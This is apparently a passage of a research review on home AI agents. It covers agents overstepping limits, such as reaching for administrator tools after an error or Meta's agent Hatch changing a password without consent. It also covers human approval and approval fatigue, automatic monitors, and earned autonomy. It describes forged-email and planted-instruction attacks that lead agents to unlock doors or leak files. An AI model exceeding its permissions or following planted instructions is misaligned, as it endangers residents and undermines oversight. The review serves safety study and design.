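| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
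| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The instruction probably helped more because it told the agent to try again, which the task usually required. Adding labels to the instruction made the results worse for the two most cautious models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The remedies sometimes reduced the share of tasks that agents finished by any means. Labels and the instruction together lowered that share by about five percentage points for Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. With labels alone, Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate fell from 82.0 to 45.2 per cent, as the model more often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist.

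The content of the labels mattered, because when the researchers replaced the privilege labels with response times in a control test, no model improved significantly, and DeepSeek-v3.2 more often used high-privilege tools too early. The privilege labels still helped the two small Qwen models when 30 per cent of their numbers were replaced with random ones. But the main labels always gave high-privilege tools higher numbers than ordinary ones, and a home system's labels may not be as good. An attacker who could change a label could also make a dangerous tool look harmless.

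Zhang and colleagues tested several instructions meant to reduce unnecessary reading by agents. Telling agents to access only the minimum data reduced the ratio of tools called to tools needed from 1.72 to 1.18, but the share of necessary tools they called also fell, from about 93 to 86 per cent. Telling them to ask a question when a request was ambiguous reduced the ratio to 1.09 and the share to 74 per cent, but nobody in the test could answer their questions, so the comparison is unfair to this instruction.

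An exact list of permitted tools removed nearly all the excess without this loss, but someone had to know in advance which tools the request required. When the list included extra tools, the agents used them roughly in proportion to their number.

Zhang and colleagues also had agents check their own plans. The agent listed the tools it intended to call, justified each one with words from the request, and removed those it couldn't justify. For moderate and vague requests on four models, the ratio fell from 2.28 to 1.68, but the share of necessary tools called also fell, from 94 to 89 per cent. Removing tools was the important step, since agents that only justified their choices called slightly more tools than before. Apparently they could find a reason for almost any tool.

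### Training agents to use less power

Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to solve the problem, since refusing harmful requests is evidently a different skill from choosing the right tool for a legitimate one. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It reduced a harmfulness score for Qwen2.5-7B from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but the model's rate of using high-privilege tools too early rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. For another small model, Ministral-8B, that rate fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent.

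Yang and colleagues then trained models to prefer less powerful tools. They first fine-tuned the models on examples of good choices, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a score for each attempt. The basic score was 1 for finishing with ordinary tools alone, 0.3 for using a high-privilege tool after trying every ordinary one, and −1 for using one earlier.

This training reduced Qwen3-8B's failure rate on ToolPrivBench from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent and barely affected its general knowledge, mathematics or tool selection. The smaller Qwen3-4B lost about three points on a test of tool selection. As with the labels, some of the improvement may come from agents using administrator tools later rather than avoiding them, because neither the test nor the training score penalises an agent for using one after each ordinary tool has failed once.

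Prompts may work nearly as well with much less effort. In Parkinson and colleagues' tests, labels and an instruction reduced Qwen3-8B's failure rate from 56.6 to 16.2 per cent. The two studies ran the model differently, so this doesn't show that prompts are better, but trying them before training the model would be sensible.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, used reinforcement learning on more realistic tasks. Their small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ran real commands inside a sealed environment. They rated each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority, including changing data, reading secrets and making lasting changes. They also set the amount of each kind that a task required. The excess for each kind of authority is

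max(authority used − authority required, 0)

Suppose a resident asks the agent to suggest a heating schedule. The task requires no authority to change anything, so if the agent adjusts the thermostat, all the authority it uses to do so is excess. If the resident had asked for the adjustment, none of that authority would be excess. The agent gains nothing by using less authority than the task requires, so the formula doesn't reward it for leaving a task unfinished.

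In training, the model scored 0.60 for completing the task and up to 0.20 for gathering enough evidence, minus a penalty for excess authority. Attempts that the environment blocked also counted against the model. After training on 1,500 tasks, the model completed 98.5 per cent of its attempts at new tasks safely, up from 64.4 per cent. The share of attempts with excess authority fell from 4.6 to 0.8 per cent.

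These figures are from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, that run reached 97.6 per cent and the others about 86 per cent, compared with 61.7 per cent for the untrained model. Most of the improvement came from learning to finish the tasks, as the share of attempts that completed the task, safely or not, rose by about 30 percentage points, while the rate of excess authority fell by less than 4 points. Even so, the training shows that a model can learn to use less authority without becoming less useful.

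The two training experiments also provide some evidence for the cost model, since penalising excess made agents use less power. They don't show that the opposite kind of training caused the excess.

### From simulated tasks to a real home

None of these tests measures how often an agent would overreach in a particular house. ToolPrivBench makes every ordinary tool fail on its first call, but real thermostats don't fail that consistently. Qwen3-30B-A3B used a high-privilege tool in 87.7 per cent of tasks with errors and in 6.1 per cent without them. If errors affected one request in a hundred, its overall rate would be about 7 per cent. An agent with no access to an administrator tool couldn't use one unnecessarily, however bad the model's choices were.

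Restraint in one test also does not guarantee restraint in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a high-privilege tool too early in only 2.6 per cent of ToolPrivBench tasks, but in FORTIS it chose too many or the wrong tools for 56.0 per cent of requests. The tests differ in their wording, their tools and what they count as excess, so a household has reason to be suspicious of a maker that advertises a single score for restraint.

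Newer models may do better, but it would be unwise to assume so. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 failed less often than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, but GPT-5.4 failed more often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Agents have also overstepped outside simulations, as when Meta's agent Hatch changed the password on an employee's account without consent.

The tests are more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating exact rates. The same model overreached much more after an error or a vague request, and usually less after a clear instruction. So a household could, for example, tell its agent to wait and try the thermostat again before it uses anything more powerful.

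### Does a count of excess calls reflect the harm?

People don't always mind unnecessary calls. Zhang and colleagues had people judge 340 of the calls that their test counted as excess. The judges didn't want 71.2 per cent of them, were neutral about 17.0 per cent and wanted 11.8 per cent. When the request was precise, they didn't want 93.3 per cent of the excess calls. This shows that the count roughly follows people's preferences, but it doesn't show how much damage the calls could do.

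Suppose one agent makes an average of 0.7 unnecessary calls per request, all of which only read the energy meter, and each call does 1 cent of harm to privacy. Another agent's only unnecessary call is to open the front door when it should only have checked the lock, which it does once in every 1,000 requests. If each wrong opening does $500 of harm, the second agent does 50 cents of harm per request, about 70 times the first agent's 0.7 cents, although the first makes 700 times as many unnecessary calls.

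Reading data can be dangerous too, because an agent that has read the door log could reveal the family's movements to a burglar who sends it a forged email. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many kinds of personal data the unnecessary calls exposed, but they weighted every kind equally, so data on when a family comes and goes counted no more than data on its electricity use.

Tu and Tu's ratings come closer to measuring harm, because they distinguish reading secrets from changing data, and local effects from broad ones. But they describe the kind of authority an agent uses, not how much its use would harm a particular household. An unnecessary command to turn off the heating could get the same ratings in summer and winter, even though it would do more harm in winter.

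## Does asking a person first prevent mistakes?

The household's limits for the door and the boiler assumed that a resident who has to approve an action always answers correctly. Suppose instead that she catches a wrong action with probability q and approves it otherwise. Without a question, wrong actions cost (1 − p)L on average, where 1 − p is the agent's error rate and L is the loss from one wrong action. A question reduces this to (1 − p)(1 − q)L, but it also costs c, the price of her attention. Asking is therefore better than acting only when

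(1 − p)qL > c

Suppose an agent that unlocks a front door is wrong to do so 1 per cent of the time, each mistake costs $500, and asking the resident first costs 10 cents. If the agent acts alone, mistakes cost an average of $5 per unlocking. A resident who catches nine in ten of them (q = 0.9) saves $4.50 per unlocking, while one who catches one in a hundred (q = 0.01) saves 5 cents, which is less than the question costs. Asking breaks even at q = 0.02.

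Asking can be worth its cost and still leave the door unsafe. If the approver catches only one mistake in ten (q = 0.1), asking saves 50 cents per unlocking, five times its cost, but the household still loses $4.50. Such a careless approver also raises the error rate below which the agent may act without asking, c/(qL), from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500, although the agent is no safer. The household then needs some other protection.

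### How often people catch a wrong action

The largest measurement of q comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask its users before it ran most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless.

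Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught it 13.6 per cent of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. At those rates, asking about the door would save 85 cents of the $5 early in a session and 25 cents later.

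Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. People may look harder at requests that affect them, such as a request to open their own front door. Two smaller studies found much higher catch rates.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond them. People who had to approve every action blocked these extra actions 59.6 per cent of the time. Some of the extra actions they approved may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might want $12 insurance that she hadn't asked for.

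In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action caught 45 per cent of the harmful requests, while those who saw the most helpful display caught about 76 per cent.

| Study | What people had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
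|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | One request in a session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | An action outside the assigned tasks | 7 of 18 requests | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | A harmful request | 6 of 12 requests | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | A harmful request | 6 of 12 requests | 75.8% |

The share of bad requests probably explains part of the gap. Someone who sees a harmful request half the time stays alert for the next one. If the agent is wrong about the door once in a hundred unlockings, a resident will approve dozens of genuine requests between bad ones. That share of bad requests is closer to the one in Anthropic's test than to those in the other two.

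People do even worse when nothing prompts them to look for a problem. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people carry out everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6 per cent noticed the deception, and technical experts were more easily fooled in some scenarios. In a home, an agent misled by a forged email may also write the approval request that the resident reads.

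Approvers also refuse legitimate requests. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people refused between 8 and 14 per cent of them, most often when they saw the fullest display. If a resident turned away 8 per cent of genuine carers, at a loss of $20 each, she would lose about $1.60 per unlocking, which would cancel much of what her catches saved. She would probably refuse a smaller share, because nearly all of her visitors are genuine.

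### Why more questions can mean less protection

Suppose the agent unlocks the door ten times a day and is wrong 1 per cent of the time. It also makes 60 changes a day to the heating and lights, of which 5 per cent are wrong and cost $2 each. If nobody checks, errors with the door cost an average of $50 a day and the other errors cost $6. If the agent asks only about the door and the resident catches 90 per cent of the errors, she prevents $45 of loss a day. If it asks about all 70 actions and she catches only 30 per cent of the errors, she prevents $16.80, and her attention costs $7 a day instead of $1.

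This decline is known as approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) modelled it with 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them hard to judge. In one version of the model, the reviewer judges 25 requests perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request until she catches only a fifth of the dangerous ones. Asking her about every action let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through. Asking about only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through, even though the agent carried out some of them without asking.

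An attacker can use the same effect. When the simulated agent asked about 88 per cent of routine actions, hiding one malicious request among 50 harmless ones succeeded 40 per cent of the time. When it asked about 26 per cent, the same attack never worked, though a longer stream of harmless requests eventually did. For example, a burglar who can email the household could try to trigger a series of routine questions about the thermostat before a question about the door.

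Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and the result follows from that assumption. The drop from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's sessions is better evidence that fatigue is real. Hossain and colleagues review older research on warnings, which also found that few people paid attention to permission screens when they installed phone apps. People accept familiar-looking consent boxes out of habit, according to that research, though well-designed warnings did better.

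However, asking fewer questions doesn't guarantee better answers. For a second group in Yan's study, a model approved eight harmless actions, so people answered ten questions instead of 18. Those ten included all seven about unnecessary actions, and people blocked 53.9 per cent of the seven, no better than the group that answered every question. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action. They answered about 11 questions and blocked only about 40 per cent of the unnecessary actions. The session took around 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter much.

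The third group did worse mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. Even for private data, where "never" would have blocked nothing they needed, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, though it feels like a cautious middle setting. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a resident's confidence in her approvals is weak evidence that they protect her.

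Sandboxing, one of two changes that cut the number of permission requests in Claude Code, lets the agent work freely inside fixed boundaries. Anthropic introduced it in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) and reports that it removed 84 per cent of permission requests in the company's own use. Letting a household's agent choose any temperature from 17 to 22 °C without asking works the same way.

The second change was an automatic check by another model, which blocks risky commands and lets the rest go ahead. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the study with the testers. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their approval would have raised that share by less than one percentage point. But in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the check missed 17 per cent, often because it treated a vague request as consent. Anthropic still advises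 people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

### What approvers stop noticing

A person who only approves actions may also become worse at taking over. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments, in fields such as aviation and process control, found that with more automation, people and machines together did better while the automation worked (rank correlation +0.51), but people did worse when it failed and they had to do the task by hand (−0.34). They also tended to know less about what was going on.

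The trade-off was steepest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, with correlations of +0.68 and −0.90, though the second figure is based on six experiments at most. The participants were mostly students, and the analysis ranked results by statistical significance instead of measuring the size of each effect, so the direction of the trade-off is more trustworthy than the exact correlations.

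This is another reason for the agent to send the resident a picture of the visitor and let the resident decide whether to open the door. The resident then has to work out who is there.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same is happening with AI agents, and that overseeing them wears down the attention and skill it requires. They recommend deliberate pauses that make people think, rotation between overseers, and practice to maintain skills. A family can't rotate overseers, but someone in the house should know how to set the boiler by hand and disarm the alarm without the agent.

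### What a request should show

Asking first doesn't prevent mistakes if the person can't tell what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle files and found that in 31 of them, the request displayed a command but not its effect. For example, approving a routine-looking setup script authorises whatever the script contains. In a smart home, "Run scene Evening 2?" is just as uninformative if the scene also disarms the alarm.

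The request should name the exact action, the reason for it, its effect and how to undo it. The reason is the hardest part to get right, because the danger may lie in an earlier step. In Hossain and colleagues' example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine. Similarly, in the household, a forged email adds "carer, 18:00" to the calendar in the afternoon. At six, the agent asks to let the carer in because the visit is in the calendar.

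A good request for that visit might read: "Open the front door for 30 seconds? A woman rang at 18:02 (see picture). The calendar lists a carer at 18:00, but an email added that entry at 15:40 today. Your mother is alone upstairs. Locking the door again won't make a visitor leave." The software should take these facts from the doorbell, the lock and the calendar's history, because the agent's account may be wrong.

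Hossain and colleagues tested how much such details help by giving four groups increasingly informative displays.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, with the user's original limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
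| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step only reorganised that information and may have had no effect, since the adjusted improvement of 8 points has a 95 per cent interval from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. Neither of the last two displays worked especially well when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. The monitor that would produce such statements in real use also missed about one violation in nine, so the display would omit some dangers.

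A fuller request takes about twice as long to read, so its value depends on how much a mistake would cost. Replacing the shortest display with the fullest would raise q from 0.45 to 0.76. For the door, that would save another $1.54 per question, far more than the 10 cents of extra attention it requires. For a heating change with a 5 per cent error rate and a $2 loss, it would save only 3 cents. The household should therefore get a detailed request about the door and no request about ordinary heating changes.

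The system should tie an approval to the exact action shown on the screen and ask again if the agent changes any detail. A refusal should also cover other routes to the same result. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, then watched the agent carry on by another approach and couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit.

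People may pay more attention when asked once about a whole plan than when asked about each step. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its individual requests. They may reject plans because they want something different, but they are evidently reading them. A family going away for a week could approve one plan covering temperatures, alarm times and expected visitors. Parkinson and colleagues similarly propose that when an agent has used up its budget for extra permissions, it should send its owner one combined request instead of many small ones.

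Buyers can't assume that products already work this way. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and finds sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

### Who answers the question in a home?

The people in these studies were awake and looking at a screen. In a home, the agent's question may reach a young child, or someone who is asleep or driving. A resident woken by the question may press whichever button silences the phone, so asking at night disturbs people more and prevents fewer mistakes.

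A child can reasonably approve warming a bedroom but not unlocking the front door, and a guest may know how cold the spare room is without knowing what the carer looks like. The household should therefore choose who can approve each action. The system should accept approval to unlock the door only from the chosen people's phones, not from whoever is nearest the kitchen speaker. People who move out should lose their approval rights, or a former partner could still let himself in.

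Residents may also disagree. If the agent asks two people and acts on the first reply, the faster one decides, and she may be faster because she didn't look at the picture. Requiring both to approve unlocking the door would raise the share of errors caught from 50 to 75 per cent if each person independently caught half. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both see the same misleading calendar entry and each may rely on the other to check. Requiring both approvals would also leave the carer outside until both had answered.

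If one resident refuses to open the door, it should stay shut while the residents talk. Anyone who is cold should be able to turn up the heating within the agreed range, since the other person loses only a little money or comfort. A landlord who pays for the fuel shouldn't be able to overrule a tenant with a baby.

### When nobody replies

Before an agent asks a person anything, it needs a rule for what to do if no one answers, and the right rule depends on the action. Claude Code ends the process when its automatic check has blocked the agent repeatedly and there is no screen on which to ask a user. Stopping is usually a sensible default for software, because the files stay as they are. It is also right for the front door, because an overconfident agent can't reliably meet the 96 per cent threshold for opening it without asking.

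In a hard frost, waiting for an answer is more dangerous than turning the heating on. If the agent is 60 per cent sure that an empty house needs heating, leaving it off loses $1,200 on average, while turning it on wastes 80 cents. If nobody answers, the agent should turn the heating on, and it can ask afterwards whether to turn it off again.

Before the agent uses either default, it can ask a second resident and then a neighbour. It should also tell the visitor that nobody has answered, so that a carer can use her own key or phone someone. Each request to open the door should expire after a few minutes, because otherwise a resident who goes through her messages at nine may open the door for someone who rang the bell at six.

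### Delays, second sensors and reports

A question beforehand is only one way to stop a mistake, and it uses up the most attention.

| Protection | When it works | Loss it suits | Household example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question beforehand | An attentive person replies in time | Sudden and permanent, from an action rare enough to ask about | Opening the door for an unexpected visitor |
| A delay with a cancel button | Someone sees the warning, and waiting does no harm | Slow to build up, or easy to reverse | Arming the alarm, or starting a new heating rule |
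| A second sensor | Its errors don't have the same cause as the agent's | Sudden and permanent, especially when nobody can reply | Checking the carer's electronic tag before the bolt moves |
| A report afterwards | Someone reads it before much harm is done | Small and reversible | Locking the door, or warming a room by one degree |

Yan suggests a short countdown with a chance to cancel for reversible actions, so that people don't have to decide about each one.

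A second sensor can check the agent's decision without taking up anyone's attention, and fatigue doesn't affect it. If the agent is wrong about 1 visitor in 100 and an independent check wrongly confirms 1 in 100 of those errors, the door opens wrongly for 1 visitor in 10,000, which meets the household's limit of 1 in 5,000. The gain disappears if both depend on the same source. A calendar and a reminder the agent copied from it are one piece of evidence, and a forged email can change both. A tag the carer carries is separate evidence, though a thief could steal it.

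Sensors can also reduce the number of questions. If a resident's phone or the carer's tag confirms nine of the ten unlockings each day, the agent has to ask about only one, and the resident is more likely to look carefully at a single picture than at the last of ten.

She can test how well she catches bad requests by having the system occasionally send her a false one that opens nothing, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands. If she approved 5 of 20 and refused the rest, her q would be roughly 0.75. Each test also takes her attention, so a household that receives few questions can run only a few tests a month, and collecting 20 would take most of a year.

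## Should autonomy grow as the system proves reliable?

Under earned autonomy, an agent starts with little freedom and gets more as its record improves. For example, a resident who has approved a heating agent's changes for a month without finding a mistake may reasonably want to let it make them without approval. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a paper on software engineering, describes three stages. At first the agent proposes and a person decides. Later the agent acts but stops for a person at consequential steps, and finally it acts freely within limited permissions.

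A record has the advantage over the agent's stated confidence that it shows what the agent did in this house, with these sensors and these people. Dropping unnecessary questions also saves the residents' attention for questions about the door. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) warn that people eventually switch off a control that interrupts them at every consequential action. They work for Pheo, which makes software for deciding when an agent must ask.

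### How many faultless actions are enough?

Suppose the agent's errors are independent and its true error rate is e. The chance that it gets n actions in a row right is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on e is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3/n

After 300 actions without an error, an AI system's true error rate could still be 1 in 100. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug researchers use the same calculation to estimate how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial had it.

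The household set its limits by comparing the cost of a mistake with the cost of a question. They require very different records:

| Action | Limit for acting alone | Faultless actions needed | Time in one home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the heating on a mild evening | 5% | About 60 | 15 days at four changes a day |
| Unlock the front door | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) | About 15,000 | Four years at ten unlockings a day, or ten years at four |
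| Turn the heating off in a hard frost | 0.005% (1 in 20,000) | About 60,000 | 3,000 years at 20 frosty nights a year |

An agent can therefore complete enough faultless actions within one home to justify autonomy where mistakes cause small losses, but not where they cause large ones. If the loss from a mistake doubles, the agent needs twice as many faultless actions.

Taneja and Weber criticise the common rule that ten clean approvals are enough. Ten successes can't distinguish a perfect agent from one with a true error rate of 25.9 per cent, though this doesn't mean the next action has a 25.9 per cent chance of failing.

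Good agents can also fail the test. An agent that wrongly opens the door once in 10,000 times has half the error rate the limit allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 15,000 unlockings without an error. Letting agents start again after each error doesn't solve this, because it gives bad agents unlimited attempts. An agent that is wrong exactly 5 per cent of the time will, by luck, get 59 heating changes right in a row after about 392 changes on average.

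A household might also object that 95 per cent confidence is stricter than its own rule, which compares average costs. If it started by treating every error rate as equally likely, its average estimate of the error rate after n faultless actions would be 1/(n + 2), so 5,000 faultless unlockings would be enough. At ten a day, that would still take 500 days.

### What a clean record can miss

An agent's record shows only the mistakes that somebody noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, on medical trials, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harms before trusting a report of none. If a resident catches a share q of the agent's mistakes and nobody notices the rest, a clean record over n actions puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 3/(qn) instead of 3/n. The paid testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. At that rate, 60 clean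 approvals of heating changes would still be consistent with an error rate of more than a third.

Taneja and Weber add that if the resident does catch the bad proposals, the actions that go ahead partly reflect her judgement. To learn how often the agent would be wrong without her, the household should count every proposal she refuses or corrects as an error, even though no harm followed.

A low error rate per action can also add up to a high risk over time. At ten unlockings a day, an agent that only just meets the limit of 1 in 5,000 has about an even chance of wrongly unlocking the door at least once in a year. Errors add up over long routines too. *From Determinism to Delegation* calculates that an agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes 20 dependent steps about 36 per cent of the time, if the errors are independent. So a good record with single heating commands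 doesn't show that the agent can close up the house for a holiday.

### Faster ways to build a record

Pooling records from many homes is the quickest way to reach 15,000 unlockings. At ten a day per home, 1,500 homes would get there in a day. But the pooled error rate can be low even if the agent is dangerous in a few homes. Suppose the agent almost never errs in 99 homes out of 100, but errs once in 100 unlockings in the last one, where the sun shines into the doorbell camera. The pooled error rate would be about 1 in 10,000, which is within the limit, but the rate in that home would be 50 times the limit.

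One day of pooled records also covers only that day's weather and attacks, and would not have shown the Nest thermostat bug. The 3/n rule assumes that errors are independent, which they aren't when homes share a fault.

The agent can also run in parallel with a resident, recording what it would have done while she decides whether to open the door. This is safe, and she can't be swayed by the agent's answer because she doesn't see it. But this method gathers evidence no faster than counting real unlockings, and someone has to work out who was right when the two disagree. It also gives no evidence about the times when no resident can decide, which is when an autonomous agent would be most useful. Burglars have little reason to send forged emails to an agent that can't open anything, so its record may look better than it would once the agent controls the bolt.

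Makers of driverless cars have the same problem on a larger scale. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles to prove a very low accident rate. According to *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017), the rarest events are often the most critical, so a lot of uncertainty remains even after millions of miles.

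*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) recommends combining road tests with evidence from the system's design and verification. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that if there is already strong reason to trust a car, the required testing could fall to a feasible amount.

A household can get some of this benefit if the door also requires a second check, such as the carer's electronic tag, because the household can then test the agent and the sensor separately. If the agent is wrong 1 time in 50 and the sensor wrongly confirms 1 in 100 of those errors, the door opens wrongly 1 time in 5,000. Testing the agent to that standard takes about 150 faultless decisions, and testing the sensor takes about 300 attempts without a valid tag, for a total of 450 trials instead of 15,000. This calculation assumes the two fail independently.

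### Does success in simulation carry over?

A simulator can run 15,000 unlockings quickly and safely, but in SimVerity, by Zhan and colleagues, a camera caught 42 brief failures among 240 light trials that had all passed in a simulator. Every light ended up in the right state, but by the 3/n rule, the rate of wrong final states could still be as high as 1.25 per cent. That would meet the 5 per cent limit for the heating, but it is about 60 times the limit for the door. Even this bound is optimistic, because the trials repeated the same commands on a few devices in one home.

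The timing of the check matters too. Zhan and colleagues point out that in the SimuHome simulator, waiting three seconds before checking raised one agent's success rate with lights from 44 to 62 per cent. A household or maker should decide what counts as an error and when to check for one before it starts counting errors.

Using a second simulator didn't help. The two simulators agreed on every case that both could judge, but the camera showed that both had missed failures. Measurements on real devices were more useful. The researchers used earlier physical trials to forecast which passes would fail, and this forecast beat a simpler one in all 11 later sessions. A table of each device's usual delays did better still in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting.

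In two other buildings, where the devices tested reported a change only after confirming it, 200 trials produced no wrong reports or wrong final states. So an agent that succeeds in simulation may do well in one house and badly in another, depending on the devices. Zhan and colleagues conclude that a result has to be established again whenever the devices, the agent or the timing of the check changes.

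The study mainly tested whether devices carried out commands as the simulator predicted, and most of those commands came from fixed plans. An agent also has to choose the right command. A simulator can test that choice only in situations someone thought to include, and a burglar will look for one that was left out. SimVerity's physical tests covered lights and harmless stand-ins, so they provide no direct evidence about locks.

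### How people extend autonomy in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among new users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user interrupts it.

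Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. These users also interrupt more often, which supports this interpretation. But people may turn off approvals because they are tired of them, a problem Anthropic describes in its account of Claude Code. Users who had bad experiences may have left before their 750th session. The product required approvals by default at the time, so some people were changing a setting they had never liked.

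Watching and interrupting suits the heating better than the door, because the bolt opens in about a second.

Anthropic also analysed nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions, and the reversible ones may also have caused lasting harm.

A person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of the calls, though Anthropic says this is probably an overestimate. The share was lower for complex tasks (67 per cent) than for the simplest ones (87 per cent), partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

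These figures come from the company that sells the agent, and its own model, Claude, classified the actions. Nearly half of the customers' tool calls and most Claude Code sessions involved software. Programmers can usually test code before they release it, but a household can't test an agent's decision to unlock a door before it takes effect. Anthropic also argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because one outside test estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50 per cent success rate, which is too low for deciding who gets into a house.

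### When should autonomy shrink again?

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users were significantly less willing to grant permissions once an agent had made a mistake. But people can only react to mistakes they notice. Everyone in the household will notice a cold bedroom, but they may never learn that the agent wrongly opened a door if nobody walked through it. The household should therefore decide in advance which events reduce the agent's autonomy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly recommends checking permissions continuously and revoking them automatically.

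| Event | Why the old record may not apply | Change until there is a new record |
|---|---|---|
| A near miss, such as almost arming the alarm while a guest is up | Whatever misled the agent may happen again | The agent only proposes arming the alarm |
| An update to the model or the agent's software | Different software now makes the decisions | Every earned setting goes back one step |
| A new device or tool | The agent has no record with it, and it may trigger existing automations | The new device starts as read-only, and linked actions need approval |
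| A new resident | The record reflects other people's habits and needs | The agent asks before it locks the door, arms the alarm or lowers the heating |
| The first hard frost | Mistakes in mild weather cost little | The agent may raise the heating alone but must ask before lowering it |

None of these changes should stop the agent from restoring the minimum temperature.

Updates are the biggest obstacle to a long record. If the maker changes the model every month, a home with ten unlockings a day collects about 300 between updates, enough to show an error rate below 1 in 100. An update can also change behaviour substantially. When Zhan and colleagues switched one agent's model and the software that served it, the share of simulated trials in which it took the expected actions rose to 100 per cent, from between 52 and 88 per cent. Another switch could lower it.

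Restarting every count after a trivial change would be excessive. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes that the owner list in advance which changes leave a permission in force. The list might include a new colour scheme in the app but not a new model or network tool. The paper also warns about changes to the task when the agent stays the same, such as moving from drafting a message to sending it. In a home, an agent may have a good record of suggesting alarm times but no record of setting them.

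Zhang and Zhang's more important proposal is a fixed ceiling on the agent's autonomy. A good record can widen the agent's autonomy below the ceiling, but only a new decision by the owner can raise the ceiling. One reason is that good performance doesn't show that the agent would resist a forged email, and another is that the agent may produce much of the evidence of its reliability. For example, a household could let the heating range grow from 19–21 °C to 17–22 °C as the record improves, but no record would let the agent turn the heating off in a frost. The proposal is a formal model, and Zhang and Zhang haven't measured how well it works.

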